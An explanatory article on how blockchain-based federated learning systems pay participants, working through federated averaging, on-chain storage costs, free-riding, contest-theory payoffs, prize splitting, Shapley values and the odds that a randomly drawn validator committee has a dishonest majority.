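# Incentive Mechanisms for Rational Participants in Blockchain-Based Federated Learning

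## Federated learning on a blockchain, and why participants are paid

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many people or organisations hold separately, without any of them handing the data over. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own device and sends back only the updated model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with mobile phones in mind. They wanted to train models that predict the next word someone types, or which photos that person will look at again, on data that includes private messages and passwords.

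Standard federated learning relies on a central server to run the training. Blockchain-based federated learning moves some or all of the server's work to a blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly so that no single one controls it. Such systems often pay participants in cryptocurrency, and the rules that determine who earns what are the system's incentive mechanism. Designers of these mechanisms generally assume that participants are rational, meaning that they choose whatever earns them the most after costs, and try to set the payments so that honest training is the most profitable choice.

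### One round of federated averaging

McMahan and colleagues' federated averaging algorithm runs in rounds. In each round, the server picks a random subset of the workers (the participants who train) and sends them the current model, a long list of numbers called parameters. Each worker trains its copy on its own data by gradient descent. It measures the model's error on a small batch of examples, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this over one or more passes through its data. It then sends the resulting parameters back as its update, and the server averages the updates to get the model for the next round.

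Workers with more data count for more. If worker k trained on n_k examples, and all K workers in the round trained on n examples between them, the new model is

w_new = (n₁/n) · w₁ + (n₂/n) · w₂ + … + (n_K/n) · w_K

Suppose three workers train a model with a single parameter, currently 2.0. Worker A has 100 examples and returns 2.6, B has 300 and returns 2.2, and C has 600 and returns 1.9. Weighting each value by the worker's share of the examples gives a new parameter of 0.1 × 2.6 + 0.3 × 2.2 + 0.6 × 1.9 = 2.06, whereas a plain average would give 2.23. A real network requires the same sum for each of its thousands or millions of parameters.

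When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition networks, the result was bad if the networks had started from different random parameters, but if they had started from the same ones, the average had a lower error on the full training set than either network alone. This is why every round opens by broadcasting the same parameters to all participants. Federated averaging needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than the standard alternative, in which workers send in a single step of gradient descent each round.

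Suppose worker A claims 900 examples instead of 100. Its weight jumps from a tenth to a half, and the new parameter is 2.30. If pay is proportional to data size, A also collects half the money. The server has no direct way to catch the lie because the purpose of the method is to keep A's data private.

### What a central server can do wrong

The server is also a weak point. McMahan and colleagues acknowledged that their scheme still requires some trust in it. That may be tolerable when a phone company improves its own keyboard, but it is harder to accept when workers are strangers who expect money. Witt, Heyer and colleagues (2022) reviewed 40 designs in *Decentral and Incentivized Federated Learning Frameworks* and pointed out that a malicious server could refuse to pay workers or exclude them at will, and that the whole system stops if the server fails. Workers may also fear that the server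 will miscalculate their contributions, as Cai, Chen and colleagues (2024) noted in their survey, *Blockchain-Empowered Federated Learning*.

A blockchain addresses these worries by spreading the record-keeping across many computers, called nodes. Each node holds a copy of the chain and follows a common procedure for agreeing on the next block of transactions. Each block includes a hash of the previous block's data. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the data, so a change to an old block shows up at once. On chains such as Ethereum, people can also store programs, called smart contracts, which run automatically when called and can hold and pay out money. The task requester, the party who wants the model, can therefore lock the reward money in a contract before training begins and leave the code to release it.

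Witt and colleagues identified four jobs a blockchain can take over from the server. It can coordinate by registering participants, counting votes or randomly choosing who does the averaging. It can store records that everyone can see and nobody can secretly edit, and it can make the payments, as it did in 26 of the 40 designs. It can also do the averaging itself, called aggregation, but it is poorly suited to that job.

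### Why the model belongs off the chain

Blockchain nodes protect the chain by repeating each other's work. Every node runs every computation in every smart contract, and every full node stores all the data. If n workers submit models over t rounds to a chain with m nodes, the total load grows with t × n × m, so Witt and colleagues question whether averaging the models on the chain is feasible.

Storing data on Ethereum is expensive. Ethereum measures computation and storage in units of gas, and each block has a gas limit, which the community has raised from 30 million to 60 million (Ethereum Foundation, 2026). A single transaction can use at most about 16.78 million gas, a cap that *Fusaka Update* (Wahrstätter, 2025) described shortly before it took effect. According to the guide *Blockchain Data Storage Strategies* on Ethereum's website, sending data with a transaction costs about 16 gas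 per byte, and storing it as contract code costs about 200.

*FWeb3* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested how fast participants can exchange models, and the smallest model it used was a four-layer image network of 5.6 megabytes. At those prices, sending one worker's update of that size for one round would use about 89 million gas, or a block and a half. Storing it as contract code would use about 1.1 billion gas, or nearly 19 full blocks. BERT-Large, a language model from 2018 with 340 million parameters, takes up about 1.4 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter, so storing one copy would take Ethereum's entire capacity for roughly 15 hours.

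Training or testing the model on the chain is even less practical. Yan and colleagues estimate that one pass of data through a modern neural network needs orders of magnitude more computation than a chain can handle. Even so, Witt and colleagues found several designs that do the averaging on the chain, and only two that try to shrink the data first. In one of those two, workers submit only their predictions on a shared set of examples, compressed to one bit each, instead of models. Many of the 40 designs also store models or updates on the chain. But the researchers who chose public chains such as Ethereum did not run their experiments on the live chains, because the cost would have been enormous.

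To run affordably on a public chain, a system has to store the models elsewhere and keep only small items on the chain, chiefly hashes, votes and payments. *DICE* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a system for adapting large pretrained models, works this way. Participants upload their models to IPFS, a file-sharing network that locates each file by its hash, and record the hash in the smart contract. Whoever downloads a file recomputes its hash. If the hash doesn't match the record, or the file can't be reached, the participant who posted it loses their share of the rewards.

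A hash fits into one storage slot, which currently costs a contract 20,000 gas according to the Ethereum Improvement Proposals, the documents that specify changes to the protocol. That price is about to change. Chowdhary (2026), in *Ethereum Sets Glamsterdam Hoodi Activation for Dec. 15*, reported that an upgrade with new gas prices will reach a test network on December 15. The gas for paying participants also adds up. Sendros, Pavlidis and colleagues (2026), in *Tokenized Reward Systems for Federated Learning*, measured 60,738 gas per participant for a contract that distributes rewards, so one transaction can pay about 270 people before it hits the cap. Their contract does not process the model, and an ordinary computer off the chain does the averaging and scoring.

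A matching hash proves that a file is the one its author posted, but not that the model inside it is any good. Someone has to load and test the model off the chain, then report a result that the contract will act on. In the default mode of FWeb3, the system that Yan and colleagues built, the task requester does this. That is quick and keeps the test data private, but it gives the requester much of the power that made the central server a worry. The payout is public and automatic, but Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the scores behind it depend on the requester's honesty. Their alternative is to have several independent parties repeat the averaging and scoring, with the contract adopting whatever result a majority reports. That costs more and takes more coordination.

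### Requesters, workers and validators

Most of these systems can be described with three roles, which Lin and colleagues also use. The task requester wants a model, publishes the task and funds the rewards. Workers train on their own data and submit updates. Validators judge the updates and, in many designs, combine the accepted ones into the new model. Depending on the design, the validator can be the requester, a separate group of checkers, the blockchain's nodes, or workers whom the system selects to judge one another.

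Participants must commit resources to this work. For BERT-Large, Lin and colleagues found that a worker needed 11 to 59 gigabytes of graphics memory under typical algorithms. A validator checking all updates at the same time needed 18 to 170 gigabytes, because the load grows with the number of workers. Designers also account for electricity, the cost of collecting data, and the risk that an update reveals something about the data behind it.

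An unpaid worker gets only a share in a better model in return. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya (2025), in *Incentive-Based Federated Learning*, call this a participation dilemma, because each participant bears the burden now, while the benefits are delayed, uncertain and shared by everyone. A hospital with excellent records may see little reason to use computing power and take privacy risks to help partners with worse data. Some data owners have no use for the model at all, and Witt, Toyoda and colleagues (2026) observe in *Democratizing Federated Learning with Blockchain and Multi-Task Peer Prediction* that compensation is their only reason to join.

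Payment attracts workers, but it also attracts free-riders, who collect rewards without doing the training or the checking. The crudest method is to return the model exactly as it was received. Adding a little random noise disguises this slightly better. A free-rider can also subtract one round's model from the next and submit the difference as if it came from training, or copy someone else's update. Validators can likewise copy each other's verdicts.

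In the three-worker example, C could return the 2.0 it received and still claim its six tenths of the pay. The average would be 2.12 instead of 2.06, and probably nobody would notice. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya report that training usually still converges with free-riders present, but the model is worse and honest workers are treated unfairly.

Poisoning is submitting an update designed to make the shared model worse. Suppose worker A, with its tenth of the data, returns 12 instead of 2.6. The new parameter becomes 3.0, far from anything the honest workers found. Any validator would notice a value that extreme, so a competent attacker would choose a less obvious one. Validators can also poison the model by approving bad updates or corrupting the combined model. Withholding the reward stops free-riders, who want the money and would rather the model came out fine, but it may not stop a poisoner,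 who might be willing to lose money to spoil the model.

### Reward minus cost

To work out how participants will behave, designers borrow from mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people end up doing what the designer wants. The starting point is a utility formula, which Witt and colleagues give in its usual form:

U = R − C

A rational participant takes the action with the highest utility U = R − C, where R is the reward the participant expects and C is what the action costs. Mechanisms differ mainly in how R depends on what the worker does. Some pay for every accepted update. Others make workers compete for a few prizes, so a worker can train well and still lose money.

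If a contract pays a reward R of 10 to everyone who submits anything, and training costs C = 4, a worker who trains earns 6 and a free-rider earns 10, so a rational worker free-rides. If the contract instead uses a check that catches a free-rider with probability p and never rejects honest work, free-riding earns (1 − p) × R on average. Training then pays better when R − C > (1 − p) × R, which simplifies to p > C/R. Here, the check has to catch more than 40% of free-riders. A higher reward or cheaper training lowers this threshold.

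The analysis gets more complicated when one worker's reward depends on what another does. Suppose nobody has test data, and the contract pays each of two workers 10 only if their updates roughly agree. Both get paid if they both train, because their results will be similar, or if they both return the old model unchanged, because their updates will be identical. If only one trains, the updates disagree and neither gets paid, since the contract has no way to check which is genuine. The table lists worker A's utility first and worker B's second.

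| | B trains | B free-rides |
|---|---|---|
| **A trains** | 6, 6 | −4, 0 |
| **A free-rides** | 0, −4 | 10, 10 |

If B trains, A gets 6 by training and 0 by free-riding, so A should train, and the same goes for B. It is therefore a Nash equilibrium for both to train. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no single participant gains by deviating alone. The rule is also incentive compatible, meaning that following the protocol is each participant's best choice when the others follow it. It is individually rational too, meaning that taking part is worth at least as much as staying out, since a worker gets 6 by training and 0 by staying out. If the reward were 3, both workers would lose money even if they trained honestly, so no rational worker would sign up.

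But the bottom right corner is also a Nash equilibrium. If only one worker switched to training, its payoff would drop from 10 to −4. Both workers prefer this outcome to the one where both train honestly, and the requester pays 20 for an unchanged model. Incentive compatibility guarantees that honesty is a worker's best response when the others are honest, but it doesn't settle what happens when workers expect each other to cheat. A validator with its own test data could eliminate this equilibrium, because an unchanged model shows no improvement on the test and the contract could then refuse to pay either worker. That only works if the validator runs the test, which also has a cost.

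## Competition for rewards: the contest and its equilibrium

Competition undermines the equilibrium in which nobody trains and everybody gets paid, because a worker who trains can take money from those who don't. *Mechanism Design for An Incentive-aware Blockchain-enabled Federated Learning Platform* (Toyoda and Zhang, 2019) proposed a scheme of this kind. *Blockchain-Enabled Federated Learning With Mechanism Design* (Toyoda, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) then set out a protocol for a public blockchain.

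Both papers draw on contest theory, a branch of economics that studies competitions in which everyone spends effort but only some win a prize. In an architecture competition, for example, every firm pays for its own drawings but only one gets the commission. Federated learning is similar because a worker has to spend electricity and computing time on training before it finds out whether its update has won anything.

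### Workers judge the previous round

The protocol needs no separate group of validators. Workers in each round judge the updates from the round before, and their votes decide who earns money. It runs like this:

1. The task requester publishes the task and funds the reward.
2. The workers in a round download the updates that the previous round's workers submitted.
3. Each worker tests those updates on its own data, ranks them by accuracy and picks the best few.
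4. The worker combines its chosen updates, trains further on its own data, and submits the result along with its vote.
5. The smart contract counts the votes and pays the previous round's workers whose updates received the most.
6. In the next round, other workers judge the new updates in the same way.

Suppose ten workers submit updates in round 5. Ten workers in round 6 each vote for the three updates they find most accurate, and the vote counts are 9, 7, 6, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. If the contest offers three prizes, the workers with 9, 7 and 6 votes share the reward for round 5. The other seven get nothing, although they also trained. The round 6 workers learn what they earned when the round 7 workers vote.

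Unlike in federated averaging, two workers in the same round may pick different updates, and so start training from different parameters.

In their 2022 review, which covers both papers, Witt and colleagues list tasks, votes and model updates as the data the design stores on the chain. A version for a public chain would have to store the updates elsewhere. They also note that neither paper includes experiments, so the argument for the design is mathematical.

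Judging also takes a lot of work. *Reward-Based 1-bit Compressed Federated Distillation on Blockchain* (Witt, Zafar and colleagues, 2021) criticises a contest-based design of this type because every worker has to review every other worker's model, which burdens the workers and keeps the system small. Ten workers judging ten updates each run 100 tests per round, and a hundred workers judging a hundred updates each run 10,000. With a model the size of BERT-Large, each of the ten workers would have to download 14 gigabytes per round before it could start training.

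### Why cheating should not pay

Toyoda and colleagues note that nobody can watch the workers, so a worker might join a round without training anything. They argue that if only workers who contributed well can earn rewards, competition "naturally prevents workers from deviating from the protocol".

The two workers from the earlier example, who each pay 4 to train, show why this could be true. Suppose the contract no longer pays each of them 10 when their updates agree, but puts the same 20 into a single prize for the better update and tosses a coin if they are equally good. On average, the payoffs are:

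| | B trains | B free-rides |
|---|---|---|
| **A trains** | 6, 6 | 16, 0 |
| **A free-rides** | 0, 16 | 10, 10 |

If B trains, A earns 6 by training and 0 by free-riding. If B free-rides, A earns 16 by training and 10 by free-riding. Each participant therefore does better by training, whatever the other does. Both would still prefer the bottom right corner, where they free-ride and split the prize, but neither can trust the other to keep free-riding. Training is the better choice in this game whenever it costs less than half the prize.

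This only works if the voters can tell which update is better and vote accordingly. The protocol gives them a motive to do so because their votes affect their own chances in the next round. A worker in round 6 trains from the round 5 updates it votes for. If it picks poor ones, its own update starts from a worse model and will probably win fewer votes in round 7. Voters also have little reason to mark down good work, because a round 6 worker can't win the round 5 reward unless it took part in both rounds.

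This argument is weak because a worker could train from the three best updates and vote for three others. The contract cannot easily check which parameters a worker started from. The worker would then lose nothing by voting dishonestly, so it would have no motive to vote honestly.

The motive also disappears at the end of the task, because nobody trains after the final round and no worker has a stake in judging it well. If workers expect careless votes on the final round, they have little reason to train hard in it. They then have little reason to choose good updates from the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The task requester can prevent this by judging the final round itself, because it wants the best possible model.

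Other designs give voters a more direct motive. In *Defending Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning with Blockchain* (2023), voters must stake tokens, and the contract rewards them or slashes their stakes depending on how their votes compare with the majority decision.

### How much effort a prize buys

Toyoda and colleagues ask how workers will behave, how much effort maximises their profits, how many of them should win a reward, and how to split the money between the winners. According to the review by Witt and colleagues, Toyoda's group uses the workers' utility to find the best level of effort when a prize is uncertain, and the requester's utility to decide how to split the prize. They count only computation as a cost, and in one of their two papers they work out how much data a worker should train on.

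Economist Gordon Tullock's contest model, the best-known in contest theory, shows how to do such a calculation. The textbook version below uses illustrative numbers, not Toyoda and colleagues' results.

Suppose n workers compete for one prize V. Worker i puts in effort xᵢ, and each unit of effort costs c. The worker's chance of winning is its share of everyone's effort, as if each unit bought a raffle ticket. If the other workers put in Y between them, worker i's expected profit is

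Uᵢ = V · xᵢ/(xᵢ + Y) − c · xᵢ

The worker should keep adding effort until the next unit adds exactly as much to the expected prize as it costs. To find that point, take the derivative of the profit with respect to xᵢ and set it to zero:

V · Y/(xᵢ + Y)² = c

The left side shrinks as xᵢ grows, so this point is a maximum. If all the workers are alike, they all choose the same effort x, which makes Y equal to (n − 1)x. Substituting that into the equation gives V(n − 1)/(n²x) = c, and therefore

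x = (n − 1)V/(n²c)

Each worker wins with probability 1/n, so its expected profit is V/n minus the cost cx, which simplifies to V/n².

With ten workers, a prize of 100 and a cost of 1 per unit, each worker puts in 9 units. Together they spend 90 to win 100, and each expects a profit of 1. The table shows what happens to a single worker that puts in a different amount while the other nine stay at 9.

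| Effort | Chance of winning | Expected prize | Cost | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5.8% | 5.81 | 5 | 0.81 |
| 9 | 10% | 10 | 9 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 15.6% | 15.63 | 15 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 19.8% | 19.80 | 20 | −0.20 |

No other level of effort does better than 9, so this is a Nash equilibrium. A free-rider earns nothing because it has no chance of winning. But honest work earns an average profit of only 1 on an outlay of 9. On average, a worker gains 91 in one round out of ten and loses 9 in each of the others. It has about a 35% chance of losing ten rounds in a row, which would leave it with a loss of 90. All ten workers would earn more if they agreed to reduce their effort, but the model assumes that each decides alone.

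More competitors buy more effort in total but less from each worker:

| Workers | Effort per worker | Total effort | Profit per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |
| 50 | 1.96 | 98 | 0.04 |

Total effort never exceeds V/c, so a requester who offers 100 can't expect more than 100 worth of work. In practice, the requester will run out of willing workers before reaching that limit, because workers also have costs that don't depend on training effort, which the formula leaves out. In Toyoda and colleagues' protocol, a worker has to download and test the previous round's updates before training. If that costs a fixed amount F, joining is worthwhile only if V/n² is at least F. With a prize of 100 and F = 4, the contest can support up to five workers.

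Testing also gets more expensive as the contest grows. If testing one update costs f, and each of n workers tests n updates, then joining is worthwhile only while V/n² is at least f × n, so the prize V must be at least f × n³. At f = 0.1, a prize of 100 supports ten workers, and twenty workers would need a prize of 800. This quantifies the complaint that contests with full peer review can't grow.

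The Tullock model treats the result as partly luck, which suits a contest whose judges make mistakes. Each voter tests the updates on its own data, so two honest voters can disagree. A common extension raises each worker's effort to a power r, so worker i wins with probability xᵢʳ divided by the sum of everyone's xʳ. The lower r is, the more the result depends on luck. The equilibrium effort is r times the earlier formula. With ten workers and r = 0.5, each one puts in 4.5 instead of 9 and earns 5.5 instead of 1. In this example, careless or inconsistent voting therefore halves the effort the requester gets, and the workers keep the difference.

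If the votes always pick the best update, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which all bidders pay their bids and only the highest wins. Suppose two workers compete for 100 and each puts in 40. Either one could raise its effort to 41 and win for certain, so 40 can't be an equilibrium, and neither can any other fixed level. In equilibrium, each worker picks its effort at random, with every level from 0 to 100 equally likely. An effort of x then wins with probability x/100, so the expected prize equals the cost of the effort. The workers put in 50 each on average, twice as much as in the raffle version, but they expect to make nothing. Accurate judging can therefore remove their reason for entering.

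### When some workers have better hardware or data

Real workers have different costs. One may own a modern graphics card and another an old laptop. A worker with noisy or scarce data also needs more computation to reach the same quality.

Suppose two workers compete for 100, and effort costs worker 1 one per unit and worker 2 two per unit. Each of them applies the rule from before:

V · x₂/(x₁ + x₂)² = 1 and V · x₁/(x₁ + x₂)² = 2

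Adding the two equations gives V/(x₁ + x₂) = 3, so the workers' total effort is 33.3. Dividing one equation by the other shows that worker 1 puts in twice as much effort as worker 2, with efforts of 22.2 and 11.1. Worker 1 wins two times out of three. After costs, worker 1 earns 44.4 on average and worker 2 earns 11.1. Both spend 22.2, but worker 1 gets twice as much training for it.

The requester loses from this inequality. Two workers with costs of 1 would have put in 50 in total. Here the weaker worker puts in less because it is less likely to win, and the stronger one also puts in slightly less, 22.2 instead of 25, because it faces weaker competition.

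If a third worker with a cost of 1 joins, worker 2 stops training and the other two put in 25 units of effort each. Against their total of 50, the first unit of effort from worker 2 would add 100/50 = 2 to its expected prize, which equals the unit's cost, so worker 2 gains nothing by competing.

A requester may not mind if weak workers leave a contest. Zeng, Zeng and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Comprehensive Survey of Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* that a few high-quality participants improve the model more than many slow ones, and that attracting many weak workers can even make training worse. If so, the contest saves the requester the trouble of screening out weak workers.

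But a worker with high costs can still have valuable data. A small clinic with old computers might hold the only records of a rare disease, and a contest would push it out just as it pushes out a worker with nothing to offer. Peer voting could make this worse, since the voters test updates on their own records, and an update that improves diagnosis of a disease none of them have seen would win few votes.

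### One prize or several

Economists were studying how to divide a fixed sum among winners long before federated learning existed. The classic result is in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (Benny Moldovanu and Aner Sela, 2001), which considers contestants who differ in ability and know only their own, and a designer who wants to maximize total effort with a fixed budget. If each additional unit of effort costs the same as the last (a linear cost) or less, the designer should put the whole budget into a single first prize. If each additional unit costs more (a convex cost), several prizes can be better.

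Adding a second prize makes contestants in the middle of the field try harder, because second place is within their reach, but it makes the strongest try less hard, because they lose less by missing first place. With linear costs, the drop in effort among the strongest is larger than the gain in the middle. With convex costs, more effort is already very costly for the strongest contestants, so shifting some money towards the middle can get more work for the same budget.

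The convex case fits federated learning because the voters rank updates by accuracy, and each additional point of accuracy usually takes more computation than the last. There is therefore a case for several prizes. The cost would be roughly linear if the voters rewarded training time instead, since a worker that trains for twice as long uses about twice as much electricity.

Workers may also dislike risk. Most simple contest models assume that a worker cares only about its average profit, so it would accept a 90% chance of losing 9 for a 10% chance of gaining 91. People who have electricity bills to pay usually also care about how likely they are to lose money.

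The standard way to model this is to assume that each extra unit of money matters less to a worker the more it already has. Suppose a worker has savings of 50 and values money by its logarithm. If it enters the ten-worker contest and everyone puts in 9, it ends up with 141 one time in ten and 41 otherwise. It values that gamble the same as having 46.4 for certain, which is less than its savings of 50, so it stays out even though the contest is profitable on average.

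Now suppose the requester splits the 100 into three equal prizes. The raffle draws three winners one after another and removes each winner's tickets before the next draw. For n identical workers and k equal prizes, the equilibrium effort is

x = (V/(kc)) · ((n − k)/n) · (1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − k + 1))

With ten workers and three prizes of 33.3, each worker puts in 7.8 units of effort instead of 9, so the requester gets 78 units in total instead of 90. But each worker now earns 2.2 on average instead of 1, and wins three times in ten. For the worker with savings of 50, entering is worth as much as a certain 50.2, so it is just willing to take part. This calculation is rough because it uses the effort levels of workers who don't mind risk, and cautious workers would choose different ones. Still, it shows why a requester might accept less effort per worker to attract any workers at all.

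Witt, Zafar and colleagues found the same split in earlier research on crowdsourcing contests, where workers recruited online compete for rewards. In contests between unequal workers, rewarding only the best performers can maximise what the requester gets, but with risk-averse workers the requester does better by offering several prizes. One proposal they mention adds a lottery so that every participant has some chance of winning, and another pays a base salary plus a bonus.

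Federated learning adds a reason to have several winners that ordinary contests lack, because the winners' models can be averaged. In *Proof-of-Collaborative-Learning* (2024), miners, the computers that maintain the blockchain, compete to train a model. They submit predictions, which their peers rank by accuracy, with ties going to the earlier submission. A smart contract collects the votes and selects the K miners with the most. An aggregator checks each winning model against the hash its miner posted in advance, then averages the models.

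In this design, the number of winners, K, also determines how much of the miners' training contributes to the shared model. If K is 1, the shared model is one miner's work. If K is 3 and there are 10 miners, the work of seven miners is wasted every round. A larger K brings in more data, but it also weakens the competition and lets in weaker models. Economic theory on prizes covers only the competition, so to choose K the requester also needs a model of how accuracy depends on the number of updates.

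### Other ways to pay

Contests are not the usual way to reward workers. According to the survey *Blockchain-Based Federated Learning System*, two thirds of the designs with a reward system pay workers by contribution. The most common measures of contribution are the dataset and the accuracy of the model, at 37.5% each.

Paying by data size is the simplest rule, since the contract only has to multiply the reported size by a rate, but it rewards workers who overstate their data. Even when reported honestly, data size can be a poor measure of contribution. Zeng and colleagues point out that accuracy doesn't rise in proportion to a worker's data, and that a large amount of poor data may not help the model at all.

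Some designs divide a fixed budget according to measured contribution. In Lin and colleagues' DICE, for example, each round has a total worker budget, and each worker's share depends on its contribution score. If the shares are strictly proportional to effort, a worker with effort xᵢ gets V · xᵢ/(xᵢ + Y), which is the formula for the expected prize in the Tullock contest. The equilibrium is therefore the same, with ten workers each putting in 9 and earning 1, except that every worker receives its 10 for certain. Under these assumptions, awarding the prize by raffle has no advantage over sharing the budget, and it deters cautious workers. A contest does need less measurement, because voters only have to say which updates are better, while sharing the budget requires a reliable score for each one.

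A requester can also offer a fixed contract, which states in advance what a worker must deliver and what it will earn. But the requester doesn't know the workers' costs, and a worker with low costs can pretend to have high ones to get better terms. In contract theory, the requester addresses this by offering a menu of contracts. Suppose some workers pay 1 per unit of data and others pay 2, and the requester offers 20 for 10 units or 40 for 30 units. A high-cost worker picks the small contract because it breaks even there and would lose 20 on the large one. A low-cost worker profits by 10 either way, so the requester can offer slightly more than 40 to make the large contract better. Each worker then chooses the contract meant for it, without anyone checking its costs.

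*Blockchain based secure and truthful entity participation scheme* uses this approach, and its simulations indicated that workers do best by disclosing their true type and putting in positive effort. Unlike in a contest, workers with a fixed contract know what they will earn before they start. But the requester has to know roughly what range of costs to expect, and someone has to check that the worker trained on 30 units.

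The Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory, is meant to pay workers exactly what they added. It considers every order in which the workers could have joined, measures how much each one improved the result on joining, and averages each worker's improvements. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, workers 1, 2 and 3 would produce models worth 5, 10 and 15 if they trained alone. Workers 1 and 2 together would produce a model worth 30, workers 1 and 3 one worth 40, and workers 2 and 3 one worth 60. All three together would produce one worth 100.

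Worker 1 adds 5 when it arrives first, 20 when it arrives second, after worker 2, 25 when it arrives second, after worker 3, and 40 when it arrives last. Three workers can arrive in six orders. Worker 1 comes first in two of them and last in two, so its average is (5 + 5 + 20 + 25 + 40 + 40)/6 = 22.5. The same calculation gives 35 for worker 2 and 42.5 for worker 3, and the three averages add up to the full 100.

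A single-prize contest judged by what each worker achieves alone would give all 100 to worker 3. Worker 1 would come last and get nothing, even though adding it to the other two raises the model's value from 60 to 100. Unlike a ranking of individual updates, the Shapley value includes that kind of contribution.

The Shapley value also takes a lot of computation. Calculating it exactly requires knowing how good the model would be for every possible group of workers, which means 7 groups for three workers, 1,023 for ten and more than a million for twenty. Zeng and colleagues describe several approximations. Some estimate the value from a random sample of groups. Others store the workers' updates and use them to reconstruct the model each group would have produced, without training it again. In FedCoin, a blockchain system, miners compete to estimate the Shapley values, and the one whose result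 is closest to the average of all the miners' results wins the right to add the next block.

A contest requires very little information compared with these rules. The requester doesn't need to know what training costs or how much each update is worth, and the budget is fixed before anyone starts. The requester also can't save money by calling good work bad, because the prize always goes to some worker. This is valuable when the workers are strangers who have no reason to trust the person paying them. But the contract also pays out when every update is poor, since the best of them still gets the most votes. Unless the requester sets a minimum standard, it pays only for relative performance, so a round in which nobody improved the model costs as much as one in which everybody did.

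## Validation by selected workers under a smart contract

Toyoda and colleagues have every worker test the previous round's updates. Other designs assign this to a small committee drawn at random from the participants, and many require members to put down a deposit before they vote.

### What validators check

A validator must check whether an update improves the model and whether the worker really trained it. An old update copied from an honest participant may score well even though the worker did no training, while a worker who trains for hours on mislabelled images still harms the model.

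The validator measures quality by running the updated model on test examples and comparing its score with a threshold. It is harder to tell whether a worker did the training. Lin and colleagues use the norm of each layer in an update, which measures how large the layer's numbers are. A copied update has the same norms as the original, so their system, DICE, rejects an update unless at least one layer's norm differs from those of earlier updates. A copier who added a little noise would change the norms and might pass this check.

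Another approach uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let anyone check that a computation was done correctly without seeing the data behind it. *ZK-HybridFL* (2026) combines these proofs with challenges. A participant who suspects that an update is invalid locks up tokens to challenge it, and oracles (outside parties that report facts to a contract) rule on the challenge. The challenger gets the tokens back if the challenge is upheld and can lose them if it isn't. Lin and colleagues preferred test scores because a cryptographic proof can't directly show whether a model performs well.

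### Who does the checking

The simplest option is for the task requester to judge the models. In *OFL-W3* (Jiang, Duan and colleagues, 2024), ten model owners sent their models to one buyer, who combined them and paid each owner according to how much accuracy fell when that owner's model was left out. The payments ranged from about 0.0004 to 0.0016 ether. The contract stored only the 32-byte identifiers of the files, so the owners had to trust the buyer's calculation.

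The blockchain's own nodes are poorly suited to evaluating models, but they can enforce the procedure without running them. In *AuditFL* (2026), every node re-executes the transactions in each block and rejects the block if any of them breaks the rules. For example, a worker can't publish an update without first reserving a ticket for that round, and nobody can use a ticket twice.

With 100 workers, full peer review takes 10,000 tests, and a committee of seven cuts this to 700. But each member still has to test all 100 updates, which is Lin and colleagues' main objection to existing systems. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, a validator needed 122 gigabytes of graphics memory to check a round's updates at the same time, which requires two data-centre graphics cards.

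### From registration to payout

The details differ between systems, but most follow roughly this sequence:

1. Participants register their blockchain addresses with the contract, as workers, as validators or for both roles.
2. Each validator locks up a deposit.
3. A random draw picks the committee for the round.
4. The members download the updates and test them on their own computers.
5. They send their verdicts to the contract, often in two stages so that nobody can copy a verdict in time.
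6. The contract counts the votes and adopts the majority's result.
7. It pays the workers whose updates passed and the validators who voted with the majority. In some systems it also slashes the deposits of those who didn't.

If every validator has an equal chance in the draw, an attacker can improve its odds by opening more accounts. Many systems therefore weight the draw by money. In the method that the Algorand blockchain introduced, each validator feeds a public random number and its own private key into a function. The function returns a number that nobody else could have predicted and a proof that the validator calculated it properly. The validator joins the committee if the number falls below a cut-off, which is higher for validators with more money. Splitting money across several accounts doesn't give a validator more votes on average. Attackers also can't tell whom to bribe until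 the members reveal themselves by voting.

Another option is to weight the draw by reputation. *Managing Federated Learning on Decentralized Infrastructures as a Reputation-based Collaborative Workflow* (Wang and Zhao, 2025) sorts participants by reputation, divides them into layers and fills a quota from each. With three layers and seven seats, the top layer gets three seats and the others get two each. Within a layer, a participant's chance is proportional to its reputation raised to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.5, a participant with four times another's reputation is only twice as likely to get a seat. Members also have to sit out for a while after serving, so a few participants with high reputations can't control every committee.

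The contract can enforce some of these steps, but it has to take others on trust:

| Step | What the contract enforces | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Only registered addresses take part | Different addresses belong to different people |
| Deposit | Nobody votes before locking up the money | The deposit is large enough to matter to its owner |
| Draw | Only members with a valid proof can vote | Nobody could steer the random number |
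| Testing | A deadline | The validator ran the test, on suitable data |
| Vote | Correct counting | Most of the committee is honest |
| Payout | The right amounts go to the right addresses | The majority's verdict was correct |

If seven validators approve an update without opening the file, the contract pays them just as it would if they had tested it.

### How often a committee goes bad

Even if most validators are honest, a random draw can produce a committee with a dishonest majority. Suppose 20% of a large pool of validators are dishonest and vote together. A committee of seven has a dishonest majority if it includes at least four of them. The chance of drawing exactly k dishonest members is

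P(k) = C(7, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8⁷⁻ᵏ

where C(7, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of seven. This gives 2.87% for four dishonest members, 0.43% for five, 0.04% for six and almost nothing for seven. Together, that is about 3.3%, or one draw in 30.

Training takes many rounds. The chance that 100 independent draws all produce an honest majority is 0.967¹⁰⁰, or about 3%, so the dishonest validators will control at least one round with a probability of about 97%. The table shows how this changes with committee size. The last column assumes that each member tests the updates of 100 workers.

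| Committee size | Dishonest majority in one round | At least once in 100 rounds | Tests per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.4% | over 99.9% | 300 |
| 5 | 5.8% | 99.7% | 500 |
| 7 | 3.3% | 97% | 700 |
| 11 | 1.2% | 69% | 1,100 |
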